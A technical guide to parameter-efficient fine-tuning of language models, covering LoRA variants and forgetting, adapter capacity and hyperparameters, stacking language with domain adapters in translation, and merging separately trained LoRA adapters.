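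Huang and colleagues attribute OFT's retention to its use of rotation, which leaves the singular values of W unchanged. Li and colleagues tested whether these values matter by restoring the originals in 108 adapted language models while keeping the new singular vectors. Task accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. LoRA had barely changed the singular values to begin with. Preserving the relations between the matrix's rows more closely did not guarantee retention either. At the largest adapter size on Llama, PiSSA disturbed these relations less than LoRA did, yet it raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.065 nats, against LoRA's 0.049.

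The studies agree about PiSSA, which forgot the most in all 39 of Li and colleagues' complete language-model comparisons at equal size and learning rate. Li and colleagues also found that DoRA had a higher average task score than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, usually with slightly more forgetting. Methods that train very few parameters keep much of the base model's ability but can fail to learn the new task. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors for shared random matrices, preserved Qwen's general score after maths training, but its medical adapter lowered the medical score from 46.4% to 28.5%.

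Plain LoRA is therefore the sensible first choice. OFT is worth trying when the training data consist of long worked answers and the adapted model must still answer other questions in the usual format. Neither study trained bottleneck adapters, so we can't rank them against the other methods on retention. Bottleneck adapters do well on small classification datasets, but they can't be merged into the base model's weights.

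The choice of type matters less with reinforcement learning. When Huang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths, the maths score rose by 12.3 points with full fine-tuning, 12.6 with OFT and 11.6 with LoRA, and the general score rose by 1 to 2 points with each. In medicine, LoRA still lost 4.2 points on the general score, while OFT lost nothing.

### How much an adapter can store

The rank of a LoRA adapter, or the width of a bottleneck adapter, limits how much it can learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this limit for LoRA by training adapters to memorise noise:

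1. Draw sequences of 64 tokens at random from a set of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704.
2. Train the adapter on the sequences. There is no pattern to learn, so the only way to predict them is to store them.
3. Compute how many bits the adapted model needs to encode each sequence. The saving below 704 is stored information.
4. Add up the savings, and repeat with more sequences until the total stops growing.
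5. Divide by the number of trainable parameters.

The results for a small model with 2.2 million weights were:

| What is trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward matrices only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
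| LoRA, rank 8, attention matrices only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

A larger adapter stores more information, both in total and per parameter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter reached 2.5 bits per parameter and was still improving when training stopped, so 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter is a reasonable working range.

These figures allow a rough check on adapter size. If the base model's loss on the new text is 1 nat per token, the text holds at most 1.44 bits per token that the model can't already predict. At that loss, the 20 billion tokens of raw text used to train Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* would hold about 29 billion bits. An adapter with 70 million parameters, about the size of a rank-28 adapter on all the main matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, can store 140 to 240 million bits, less than 1% of that. Learning a subject doesn't require memorising its texts word for word, so the adapter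 needs to store less than the full amount, but a gap this large is consistent with LoRA's poor results in continued pre-training. The instruction sets in the same study had 73 and 103 million tokens, or about 105 and 150 million bits at the same loss. On these, high-rank LoRA could keep up with full fine-tuning.

Giving an adapter more capacity than the task needs can increase forgetting. Li and colleagues trained LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B with 20,000 maths problems, and tuning gave them the same learning rate at every rank. Going from rank 7 to rank 30 raised the GSM8K score from 70.8% to 71.9%, which is about as much as scores varied between seeds. Forgetting rose by 70%, from 0.029 to 0.049 nats.

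High-rank adapters also leave much of their capacity unused. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured this with the effective rank of an update:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (sum of all σ)

Here σᵢ are the update's singular values. A rank-2 update has an effective rank of 2 if its strengths are equal, but about 1.4 if they are 9 and 1. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA adapters with a configured rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361, and the ratio of effective to configured rank fell as the configured rank grew.

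Sawada and Goyal then added a term to the training loss that rewards an evenly spread update. In the rank-896 experiment, which trained on a mixture of maths, translation and Hausa instructions, the term lowered perplexity from 4.77 to 4.53 on the training mixture and from 19.6 to 14.7 on Wikipedia text. A weaker version lowered Wikipedia perplexity at every tested rank from 16 upwards on three models. The adapters still put about 97% of their strength into directions unlike the base model's, as ordinary LoRA does. Spreading the update seems to reduce forgetting even when its directions are new, which agrees with Xie and Alanwar's finding that a spread-out update needs more total strength to create an intruder. Their experiments used models of up to 7 billion weights.

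No capacity measurement of this kind exists for bottleneck adapters. In older work on BERT by He and colleagues, choosing the width separately for each task produced about half of the adapters' gain over full fine-tuning, which is a reason to try several widths.

### Attention layers or feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers are the better place for a small adapter. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, adapters stored 1.5 times as much information there as adapters of the same size in attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B they stored more than four times as much (2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53). Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter changes the activation at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

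Experiments on forgetting support the same conclusion. In three small models, Han and colleagues froze one part at a time and fully fine-tuned the rest on English or Korean instructions. Freezing attention reduced forgetting by 7 to 43% and learning by at most 1.5%. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced forgetting by 8 to 48%, but it also reduced learning by 4 to 26%.

These results suggest that LoRA on the feed-forward layers alone could learn nearly as much as LoRA on all the main matrices and forget less. The evidence is indirect because the freezing experiments used full fine-tuning and the storage experiments did not measure forgetting. Adapting all seven main matrices in each layer, as Li and colleagues did, remains the best-tested choice. If that adapter forgets too much, a feed-forward-only adapter is easy to try next.

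### Scaling constant, learning rate and caps

The scaling constant α/r and the learning rate together control most of an adapter's update strength, and they are easy to change by accident. For example, a developer who raises r from 8 to 16 but leaves α at 16 halves the constant from 2 to 1. A variant called rsLoRA divides α by √r instead of r, so with α = 128 and r = 64 the constant is 16 instead of 2.

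The best learning rate can differ between base models. Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the same maths data. At the middle adapter size, the best rate was 0.00001 for Qwen and 0.0003 for Llama, a thirtyfold difference.

Xie and Alanwar turned their critical-strength formula into a limit on each layer. The limit is a fraction β of θ, the strength at which a new direction stands out from the base matrix. If θ is 3 and β is 0.7, the rule lowers α in any layer that would otherwise finish training with a strength above 2.1. It never raises α. They tested it on Mistral-7B with rank-256 adapters for maths, the most fragile case they had found:

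| Set-up | Added perplexity on Wikipedia text | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0 | 62.6% | not reported |
| Usual settings | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| α capped in each layer | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| Learning rate halved, no cap | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

The benchmark ranges in the third row cover more than one capped version. The standard error on 500 GSM8K problems is about 2 points, so the table shows that a weaker update did not hurt the maths score, but any apparent improvement could be noise.

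A uniform cap, which lowered α by the same factor in every layer, worked about as well as the per-layer cap. Halving the learning rate worked at least as well as either cap and needs no formula; it cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. On this evidence, the total strength of the update matters much more than how it is divided among layers.

The formula is still useful for deciding whether a weaker update is worth a new training run. For Qwen2.5-7B, which was already far below its threshold, halving the rate reduced the added perplexity only from 0.35 to 0.14 and left the benchmark scores unchanged. Pushing Qwen's layers up towards the threshold raised the added perplexity to 0.99. The formula needs one constant from an earlier run, and Xie and Alanwar did not test whether that constant transfers between model families.

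An adapter's strength can also be limited during training. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, write the adapter as UΣVᵀ, so that its strengths are explicit numbers, and clip any that exceed a chosen quantile of the base matrix's singular values. They report better task scores and less forgetting than with ordinary LoRA. The limit depends only on the base matrix, so it needs no trial run, but the quantile has to be tuned.

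An adapter's strength can also be reduced after training, without further training. For LoRA, this is done by multiplying the finished update by a factor s between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues swept this factor and found that supervised training usually makes the update too strong. A somewhat weaker update recovered general ability and kept much of the gain on the target task. With OFT on Qwen2.5-7B, reducing the rotations to a setting of 0.4 raised the maths score from 46.9% to 48.1% and the general score from 44.4% to 47.5%, slightly above the base model's 47.0%. Adjusting each layer separately was no better on maths, and stopping training early did not produce the same trade-off. The factor has to be chosen on development data, because choosing it on test scores favours values that scored well by chance.

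### The output head

LoRA leaves the output head frozen by default, and developers should normally keep it frozen, because training it lets the scores of tokens missing from the new data drift downwards. The head does need training if the data contain tokens the model can't already produce, such as newly added ones, because it has no useful rows for them.

Before training, a developer can use token counts alone to compute the share of positions in general text whose correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. This share ranked Han and colleagues' datasets by how much forgetting they caused, but it does not predict how large the loss will be, so there is no universal cut-off.

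If the head has to be trained, the remedy is to raise Adam's ε from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for that matrix only. Each weight then keeps roughly this fraction of its normal step:

√v / (√v + ε)

where v is the running average of its squared gradient. A typical output weight has a √v below 0.0000001 and keeps less than a thousandth of its step. A typical weight elsewhere in the model would keep between a twentieth and a third, so applying the larger ε everywhere would slow learning.

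In full fine-tuning on Korean, the change removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, without hurting learning. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it also removed most of the damage from training the head alongside LoRA, but that adapter still caused about twice as much forgetting as the one with a frozen head.

Mixing in a little general text reduces forgetting further. On the same model with full fine-tuning, the larger ε alone removed 69.5% of the forgetting, a 1% share of old text alone removed 27.7%, and the two together removed 79.8%. The larger ε failed when the learning rate was so high that the model collapsed, and in one model two of six seeds recovered little and learned less. It applies only to optimisers that rescale each weight's step as Adam does.

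LoRA may be a poor choice for teaching a model a new language. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on Korean, a rank-16 adapter with a frozen head caused only 12% less forgetting than full fine-tuning and learned 27% less. Full fine-tuning with the larger ε caused far less forgetting and learned as much as it did with the smaller ε.

### One case worked through

Suppose a developer wants Llama-3.1-8B to solve school maths problems, has 20,000 worked solutions in English, and needs the model to stay useful for everything else. Most of the numbers come from Li and colleagues' experiments on this model.

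1. **Freeze the head.** The data are in English and need no new tokens. If the adapted model's errors cluster on a few symbols it almost never produces, the head needs training after all, with the larger ε. If a developer has trained the head and loss on general text jumps, mostly on words absent from the maths data, training it was the mistake.
2. **Start with plain LoRA on the attention and feed-forward matrices.** The choice of type is in doubt if a tuned adapter stays well behind a tuned full fine-tuning run and a higher rank doesn't close the gap.
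3. **Set the rank to 8.** At no more than 768 tokens each, the solutions come to at most 15.4 million tokens, or about 22 million bits at a loss of 1 nat. A rank-7 adapter on this model has 18.4 million parameters and can store at least 37 million bits. The rank is too low if the training loss levels off early at every learning rate. It is too high if halving it leaves the development score within the variation between seeds and lowers the loss on general text.
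4. **Set α to twice the rank and search over learning rates.** Five rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one seed each, then two more seeds for the best two, make nine runs. The developer keeps the lowest rate whose development score matches the best within the variation between seeds. The rate is too low if the score is still climbing when training ends. It is too high if the loss on general text keeps rising after the score has stopped improving.
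5. **Try the finished adapter at s = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.** If a weaker setting scores as well on the development problems, it is the better one to keep. If it scores higher on both maths and general text, training overshot, and the next run should use a lower learning rate.
6. **Run the full set of probes with the adapter on.** If IFEval or WinoGrande has collapsed while loss on Wikipedia text has barely moved, the model has probably picked up the answer format of the maths solutions. A weaker update may help, but so may shorter solutions, reinforcement learning or OFT, and reading some of the failed answers will show which to try first.

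## Stacking a language adapter with a domain or task adapter

A developer with one well-tuned adapter often wants the model to do something else at the same time, such as translating medical text into a language the base model handles poorly. Training an adapter for every pairing of 12 languages and 4 domains would take 48 adapters, while training separate language and domain adapters and stacking them as needed would take only 16. Stacking works well when the model's output is a label, but it often fails when the model has to write in a language that was missing from the domain or task adapter's training data.

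### Two adapters in one layer

Let LA(h) be the correction that a bottleneck language adapter computes from an activation h, and let DA be the same for a domain adapter. In serial stacking, the layer computes

z = h + LA(h)

output = z + DA(z)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

output = h + LA(h) + DA(h + LA(h))

The domain adapter therefore works on an activation that the language adapter has already changed. Reversing the order would give h + DA(h) + LA(h + DA(h)), which is generally a different output. For example, suppose the activation is a single number, h = 1, with LA(x) = −2 ReLU(x) and DA(x) = 3 ReLU(x). If the language adapter comes first, it changes the activation to −1, the domain adapter adds 0, and the output is −1. If the domain adapter comes first, it changes the activation to 4, the language adapter subtracts 8, and the output is −4.

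Swapping the language adapter can make the domain adapter fail. With the same numbers, suppose the domain adapter was trained on top of a French adapter, LA(x) = ReLU(x), so it always received z = 2. A Portuguese adapter, LA(x) = −2 ReLU(x), then replaces the French one and produces z = −1. The domain adapter's ReLU turns this into zero, and the domain knowledge is lost. In a real model, the domain adapter could just as well make a large, unsuitable correction, since no training example produced such a z and training therefore never discouraged that response. The next layer's adapters also receive an unfamiliar activation as a result.

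LoRA updates added to the same weight matrix have no order, because both act on the same input. But they still change the activations that reach later layers, so an adapter in those layers can receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

### Swapping languages under a fixed task adapter

The best-known success with stacking is MAD-X, which Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, built on XLM-R, a model pre-trained on 100 languages. XLM-R reads text and fills in hidden words, and it doesn't write long answers. The method has three steps:

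1. For each language, train a language adapter on Wikipedia text by hiding words and making the model predict them.
2. Insert the frozen adapter for a language with labelled data, such as English. Stack a new task adapter on top and train only that one on the labelled data.
3. To use the task in another language, such as Quechua, replace the English adapter with the Quechua one and leave the task adapter alone.

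Another small module adjusts the token embeddings for each language. The language adapters had a bottleneck size of 384, and the task adapters had a bottleneck size of 48. Together, the modules added 8.25 million parameters, about 3% of XLM-R's parameter count.

The main test was finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Pfeiffer and colleagues used 16 languages, eight of them absent from the pre-training data of both XLM-R and multilingual BERT, and trained on each language in turn before testing on all 16. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false names, was 32.6 with full fine-tuning of XLM-R and 29.8 with task adapters alone. Adding language adapters to the task adapters raised the score to 37.6, and adding the embedding module as well raised it to 38.2. Full fine-tuning after extra pre-training on the target language reached 35.2, but required a separate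 copy of the whole model for each language.

The gains were largest for languages with little or no pre-training text. On a question-answering test in 11 languages with plenty of text, MAD-X only matched full fine-tuning. It also gained less on multilingual BERT, where the average rose from 37.1 to 38.6.

Üstün and colleagues tested whether separate language and task adapters were necessary. Their system, Hyper-X, is a single network that generates an adapter for any task and language, including combinations not in its training data. They trained it on named-entity recognition in some languages and part-of-speech tagging in others. On the missing combinations, it scored 62.3 on named-entity recognition, the same as a version of MAD-X trained on several languages, and 67.9 on part-of-speech tagging, where that version scored 69.0. Hyper-X took 18 hours to train, compared with 116 for MAD-X.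 MAD-X was better on languages absent from the base model's pre-training.

In all these tests, the model chose labels or marked a passage in the input. A task adapter that recognises names can give the same label in any language if the language adapter turns the text into activations the task adapter can use.

### Learning how much to use each adapter

Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*, combined adapters without stacking them one on another. They first trained one bottleneck adapter for each of 16 English classification tasks. For each target task, they then froze the base model and all 16 adapters and trained a small attention mechanism in every layer to mix the adapters' outputs. If h is the output of the layer's feed-forward part and zₙ is the output of adapter n, the mechanism computes

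sₙ = softmax over n of (Q h) · (K zₙ)

output = Σ sₙ V zₙ

where Q, K and V are the trained matrices. The weight sₙ depends on h, so the model can use different adapters for different words. Every adapter receives the activation it would have received on its own in that layer, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that stacking causes there.

On BERT, average accuracy over the 16 tasks was 77.33% with the mixture of adapters, 76.05% with each task's own adapter alone and 75.51% with full fine-tuning. Three tasks, which improved by 5 to 6 points each, accounted for more than four-fifths of the gain over single adapters. On MNLI, which has a large dataset, the other adapters did not help, as accuracy was 84.28% with the mixture and 84.32% with the task's own adapter alone.

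AdapterFusion doesn't solve the missing combination, because it needs labelled data for the target task to train the mixture. It also loses much of the saving in size, since its matrices for a single task add 20 to 40% to the base model's parameter count, according to *I2I* (2023).

### A medical translator that answered in English

Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested the swap on translation, which requires the model to write text. Their base model translated among 12 European languages, using an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. They trained an adapter for each language on general web text, with the source language's adapter in the encoder and the target language's in the decoder. They then froze these adapters and trained medical adapters on top, using medical translations among only English, French, German and Czech.

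The medical test covered 11 languages, or 110 translation directions, and training had covered only 12 of those directions. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Percentages in brackets show the share of translations in the right language and appear only where that share was below 90%.

| Set-up | Between trained languages | Untrained into trained | Trained into untrained | Between untrained languages |
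|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language adapters only | 29.6 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Medical adapters in encoder and decoder | 44.0 | 36.7 | 20.1 (71%) | 19.9 (76%) |
| Medical adapters in encoder only | 42.6 | 34.0 | 27.0 (89%) | 24.6 (88%) |
| Medical adapters in decoder only | 41.7 | 40.7 | 22.5 (77%) | 22.0 (77%) |
| Decoder only, language adapters unfrozen | 45.8 | 36.6 | 0.0 (1%) | 0.0 (2%) |
| Full fine-tuning on medical text in all languages | 43.9 | 44.8 | 44.2 | 44.2 |

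Stacking a medical adapter raised the score by 14 points on the 12 trained directions, but lowered the average across all 110 directions from 30.2 to 26.9.

These failures are called off-target translation. When asked to translate French into Portuguese, the model sometimes wrote whole sentences in English, left French phrases untranslated, or mixed English words into Portuguese sentences. The base model and its language adapters could write all these languages, so the medical adapters had suppressed an ability that was still in the frozen weights.

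Stacking worked when training covered every pairing of language and domain. In another experiment, Cooper Stickland and colleagues trained language and domain adapters together on four domains and all language directions. The stack scored 44.0 on medical text and 20.1 on translations of the Koran. Language adapters alone, enlarged to the same total number of parameters, scored 43.7 and 17.6.

### What caused the failure

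Medical knowledge carried over to new input languages but not to new output languages. Translating from an untrained language into a trained one swaps only the language adapter in the encoder, and the score in this direction rose from 30.8 to 36.7. Translating the other way swaps only the language adapter in the decoder, and the score fell from 30.0 to 20.1. This pattern fits the success of MAD-X, whose tasks did not require generating text in a new language.

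The explanation does not hold for every dataset. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues repeated the experiment on translations of the Koran, with about a tenth as much text per language direction, the stack also failed at translating from untrained into trained languages. It scored 0.137 on chrF, a measure of matching character sequences that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.328 for language adapters alone. When they trained the domain adapter on English, French, Italian and Spanish instead, the same set-up scored 0.362. Even translation from an untrained language can therefore depend on which languages the domain adapter was trained on.

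Medical adapters did less harm in the encoder alone than in the decoder alone, but translation into untrained languages was still worse than with language adapters alone. When the medical adapters were only in the first three layers of the encoder, 35% of translations from trained into untrained languages were in the right language, compared with 83% when they were in the last three. Neither setup had medical adapters in the decoder, so early changes to the encoder's activations must have been enough to make the decoder produce the wrong language.

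The collapse to 0.0 shows that two adapters can come to depend on each other. When the language adapters stayed trainable and there was no domain adapter, 93% of translations into untrained languages were still in the right language. Adding a medical adapter to the decoder reduced this to 1%. The four trained language adapters and the shared medical adapter likely changed together, with the medical adapter taking over part of producing those four languages. The other language adapters had not changed with it. Freezing the language adapters limits this, but the medical adapter can still learn to favour the trained languages.

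MAD-X and the translation system also connect the adapters differently. MAD-X adds the task adapter's correction to the feed-forward output from before the language adapter acted, rather than to z, so the language adapter's correction reaches the next layer only through the task adapter. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried this version with extra training data, 92% of translations into untrained languages came out in the right language, against 94% with their own version. The connection therefore doesn't explain why MAD-X succeeded. The adapters' width might, because the task adapters in MAD-X had a bottleneck of 48 numbers, while the medical adapters had one of 1,024, which leaves far more room to store patterns specific to one language. None of these experiments tested this by varying the width.

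### Three repairs and what they cost

Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried three remedies, separately and together. All scores below are BLEU, and the language adapters stay frozen in every set-up.

| Repair | Between trained languages | Untrained into trained | Trained into untrained | Between untrained languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 36.7 | 20.1 | 19.9 |
| Random skipping | 42.6 | 36.7 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
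| Back-translation | 43.2 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 28.0 |
| Back-translation and skipping | 42.2 | 37.0 | 36.5 | 30.2 |
| Back-translation, medical adapters in decoder only | 40.9 | 38.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |

Random skipping omits a layer's medical adapter 20% of the time during training, so the adapters above learn to handle activations that only a language adapter has changed. This needs no extra data, but it raised the share of translations in the right language only from 71% to 82%, and performance on the trained pairs fell slightly. It helped much more when the language adapters were unfrozen: the score for translating from trained into untrained languages rose from 0.0 to 23.9.

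Back-translation supplies training data for the missing languages. For example, the developer takes medical text in Portuguese, has the existing model translate it into English, and trains the medical adapter with the machine-made English as the source and the original Portuguese as the target. The adapter is then trained with every language as an output. This was the only remedy that made translation into the missing languages better than with language adapters alone.

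The developer needs medical text in every language and must repeat the translation for each new domain. Putting medical adapters only in the decoder worked best overall, but the score between trained languages still fell by 3 points, and translation between untrained languages scored 9 points below full fine-tuning on real medical translations. Translation into English was no better than with the language adapters alone. The adapter method trained 6.3 million parameters, compared with 79 million for full fine-tuning.

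Changing where adapters are placed can help in some translation directions without any new data. Placing medical adapters only in the decoder works best from untrained into trained languages, scoring 40.7. A developer can therefore keep several medical adapters and choose one for each direction, but this requires storing more modules and writing rules to select them.

### Language and task LoRAs in recent models

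Most recent work uses LoRA and adds the updates together instead of stacking modules. The models are larger, and most have no separate encoder. In those models the same layers read the question and write the answer, so a developer can't confine the domain adapter to the encoder, which was the least harmful placement in 2021. The results are still mostly the same as before, in that classification usually works after the adapters are combined, but generating text in the new language often doesn't.

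*One Domain, Many Tongues* (Li, 2026) is the closest modern parallel. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers questions about images mainly in English. Li trained a domain LoRA on English questions about satellite photographs and a language LoRA on Spanish and Vietnamese text without images, then added both updates to the base weights. Li tested whether the resulting model could name the type of scene in a photograph when asked in Spanish or Vietnamese, a combination absent from training.

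| Model | Spanish: correct | Spanish: correct and in Spanish | Vietnamese: correct | Vietnamese: correct and in Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.0% | 32.4% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Both LoRAs, 1,000 training steps | 47.6% | 13.9% | 32.9% | 7.9% |
| Both LoRAs, 2,000 training steps | 63.3% | 4.3% | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| Both LoRAs with an overlap penalty | 78.7% | 58.2% | 63.5% | 59.4% |

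With longer training, the model recognised more scenes but named almost all of them in the wrong language. The combination also damaged text-only reading comprehension. Accuracy in Spanish fell from 70.0% to 29.4% after 1,000 steps, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

Li's repair adds a penalty to the training loss. For a domain adapter B_D A_D and a language adapter B_L A_L on the same matrix, with their rows and columns scaled to equal length, the penalty is

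‖A_D A_Lᵀ‖² + ‖B_Dᵀ B_L‖²

The first term is zero when the two adapters respond to perpendicular input directions, and the second is zero when they write to perpendicular output directions. Reading comprehension stayed within about 2 points of the base model's. Li also tried a penalty on behaviour, training each adapter so that its predictions on its own data stayed the same when the other was added. That preserved more reading comprehension than plain training, but only 5.2% of Spanish answers and 3.5% of Vietnamese ones were correct and in the right language. Matching behaviour on the training data cannot control what happens on a Spanish question about an image, because the training data contain no such questions.

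This is strong evidence that the two adapters interfered and that the interference can be avoided. The evidence comes from one base model, a short training budget and answers that only name a scene. Li reports that languages written in non-Latin scripts remain a problem.

Results are similar for longer output. Bohdal, Ozay and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models*, asked models with 1 to 1.6 billion weights to summarise an English dialogue in Spanish, French or German. A larger model judged whether each answer succeeded. Averaging a summarisation LoRA and a translation LoRA succeeded 0.33% of the time, no better than the base model's 0.44%. Summarising with one adapter and translating with the other in a second pass succeeded 72.9% of the time. A single LoRA trained on translated summaries succeeded 49.9% of the time.

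Bohdal and colleagues also trained a small correction on top of the averaged adapters, using 10,000 examples of the combined task. The correction took up 0.32 megabytes, compared with 57 for the jointly trained LoRA, and with it the averaged adapters succeeded 65.2% of the time. The same correction trained without the two adapters reached 63.2%, so nearly all of the performance came from the examples of the combined task, as it had from back-translation in 2021.

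*DeltaMerge-LowRes* (Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong, 2026) offers the best comparison of labelling tasks with writing tasks. The study trained language LoRAs on plain text in four African languages and task LoRAs on 256 English examples, using two older multilingual models. Adding the language update hardly changed scores for sorting news by topic (52.9 with the task update alone, 52.6 with both) or for finding names (66.5 and 66.6). For summaries, it raised the chrF score, scaled here from 0 to 100, from 2.1 to 7.5 in Amharic but lowered it from 18.9 to 10.6 in Yoruba. A merging rule that discards conflicting changes did better on average, scoring 18.6 compared with 13.8 for the task update alone. The task-only and plain-addition results for summaries come from a single training run, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

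*Language and Task Arithmetic with Parameter-Efficient Layers for Zero-Shot Summarization* (2023) describes experiments on Google's PaLM 2 that added a summarisation LoRA trained on English to a LoRA for the target language. Subtracting an English LoRA from the sum consistently beat adding alone. An adapter trained on English summaries probably also learns to write English, which the subtraction would partly remove.

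*Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that averaging a task LoRA with one trained to align the model's internal representations of different languages improved transfer about as much as training for both goals together. The alignment adapter made the representations of different languages more alike, which gives the task adapter more familiar inputs.

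Some language LoRAs harm a model's performance even when used alone. *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LoRA methods across 200 languages. The adapters reliably improved prediction of translation data, especially for languages with little text, but consistently made reading comprehension worse. A model that combines one of these adapters with a domain or task adapter can have the same loss.

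Sometimes a developer can do without a language adapter. In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) trained LoRAs on English data alone. In other languages, these generally did as well as LoRAs trained in those languages at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at finding answers in a passage, but usually not at solving maths problems. The maths result covers only four pairings of model and language, because in the other 23 the LoRA trained on 5,000 examples in the target language scored below the base model.

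In the four remaining pairings, the English adapter's weakness was mainly in the early and middle layers. Further training on 500 target-language problems closed most of the gap when it changed only the first or middle third of the layers, and helped least when it changed only the last third. This agrees with the 2021 encoder result on one point, that an adapter can fail in a new language because of how the model processes the input, even though the error appears in the output.

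### Testing a new pair of adapters

A developer cannot predict how a pair of adapters will perform from their individual scores, and so has to test them together. The test should cover every combination of language and task that the model will be used for, especially those absent from training.

1. **Draw up the full grid.** List input languages, output languages and tasks, and mark the combinations that appear in the training data. In the medical case, 98 of the 110 directions were unmarked. Report the marked and unmarked groups separately, because an average can hide a collapse.
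2. **Run four models on each combination:** the base model, the language adapter alone, the domain or task adapter alone, and both. If both together score below the language adapter alone, the domain adapter is doing harm there.
3. **Measure the share of outputs in the right language.** Run the language detector on the reference answers first. In the 2021 experiment, even the best models reached only about 95%, so a score of 95% was effectively perfect. Leave out prompts that explicitly ask for another language, as *TLPO* (2026) recommends.
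4. **Count answers that are both correct and in the right language.** Accept a correct answer in any language for the plain accuracy score. Li found that scoring against translated answers alone made a model that answered in English look as if it could not recognise the scene.
5. **Read some failures.** A mixed sentence, a copied source sentence and a fluent answer in English can get similar scores from an automatic measure.

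The result in step 3 depends on whether lines, whole responses or tokens are counted. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) uses both the share of lines in the right language and the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. If ten responses have five lines each and five of the responses contain one English line, the first measure gives 90% and the second 50%. The same paper found that Llama3-8B often switches into English without any language adapter, so the comparison should include the base model. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) also counts single tokens by their Unicode characters. This detects an English word in a Hindi sentence but can't separate English from Spanish, because they share an alphabet.

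About 200 outputs per combination are enough for a first check. If 95% of outputs are right, the standard error with that sample size is 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 71% would be unmistakable and a fall to 89% would probably be detectable.

If a combination fails because of the language, the easiest fix to try is using a weaker domain adapter, or one on fewer layers, and then rerunning the grid. If that doesn't help, training on a few hundred to a few thousand examples of the missing combination will probably help more than tuning the separate adapters further. When no such examples exist and quality matters more than speed, running the model twice, with one adapter each time, avoids the conflict.

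## Merging task adapters that were trained separately

A developer with LoRA adapters for several tasks, all for the same base model, can merge them into a single model that does all the tasks by adding every adapter's update to the base weights. The merged model is as small and fast as the base model and needs no task label. But every adapter now acts on every input, including inputs from the other adapters' tasks. In one recent test, adding four public adapters to a model at full strength lowered its programming score by more than a quarter, even though one of the four was a programming adapter.

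All the results below come from LoRA, because bottleneck adapters can't be folded into the weights.

### Adding the products or adding the factors

Leaving out the scaling constant, each LoRA update is the product of two factors, B and A. There are two ways to add adapters 1 and 2. Multiplying first and then adding gives

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Adding first and then multiplying gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

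The last two terms, called cross-terms, were never trained. B₁ was trained to turn the output of A₁ into a useful correction. The term B₁A₂ instead applies B₁ to the output of A₂, and *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees the two fit together.

To see the difference, let B₁ = (1, 0), A₁ = (1, 0), B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (1, 1). Each adapter multiplies the input by its A to get one number, then multiplies its B by that number. For the input (1, 0), both adapters get the number 1.

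- Adding the products gives 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1).
- Adding the factors gives B = (1, 1) and A = (2, 1). The new A turns the input into 2, and the output is (2, 2).

For the input (0, 1), A₁ gives 0, so the summed products return only adapter 2's output, (0, 1). The summed factors return (1, 1), because the cross-terms add output in adapter 1's direction even though adapter 1 alone outputs 0 for this input.

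Adding the factors also makes the result depend on which factors training happened to produce. If both B₁ and A₁ change sign, their product is unchanged, so adapter 1 behaves exactly as before. But the summed factors become B = (−1, 1) and A = (0, 1), and the output for (1, 0) is now (0, 0) instead of (2, 2). Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, note that infinitely many pairs of factors give the same update, and that the starting values, the data order and the seed determine which pair a training run produces.

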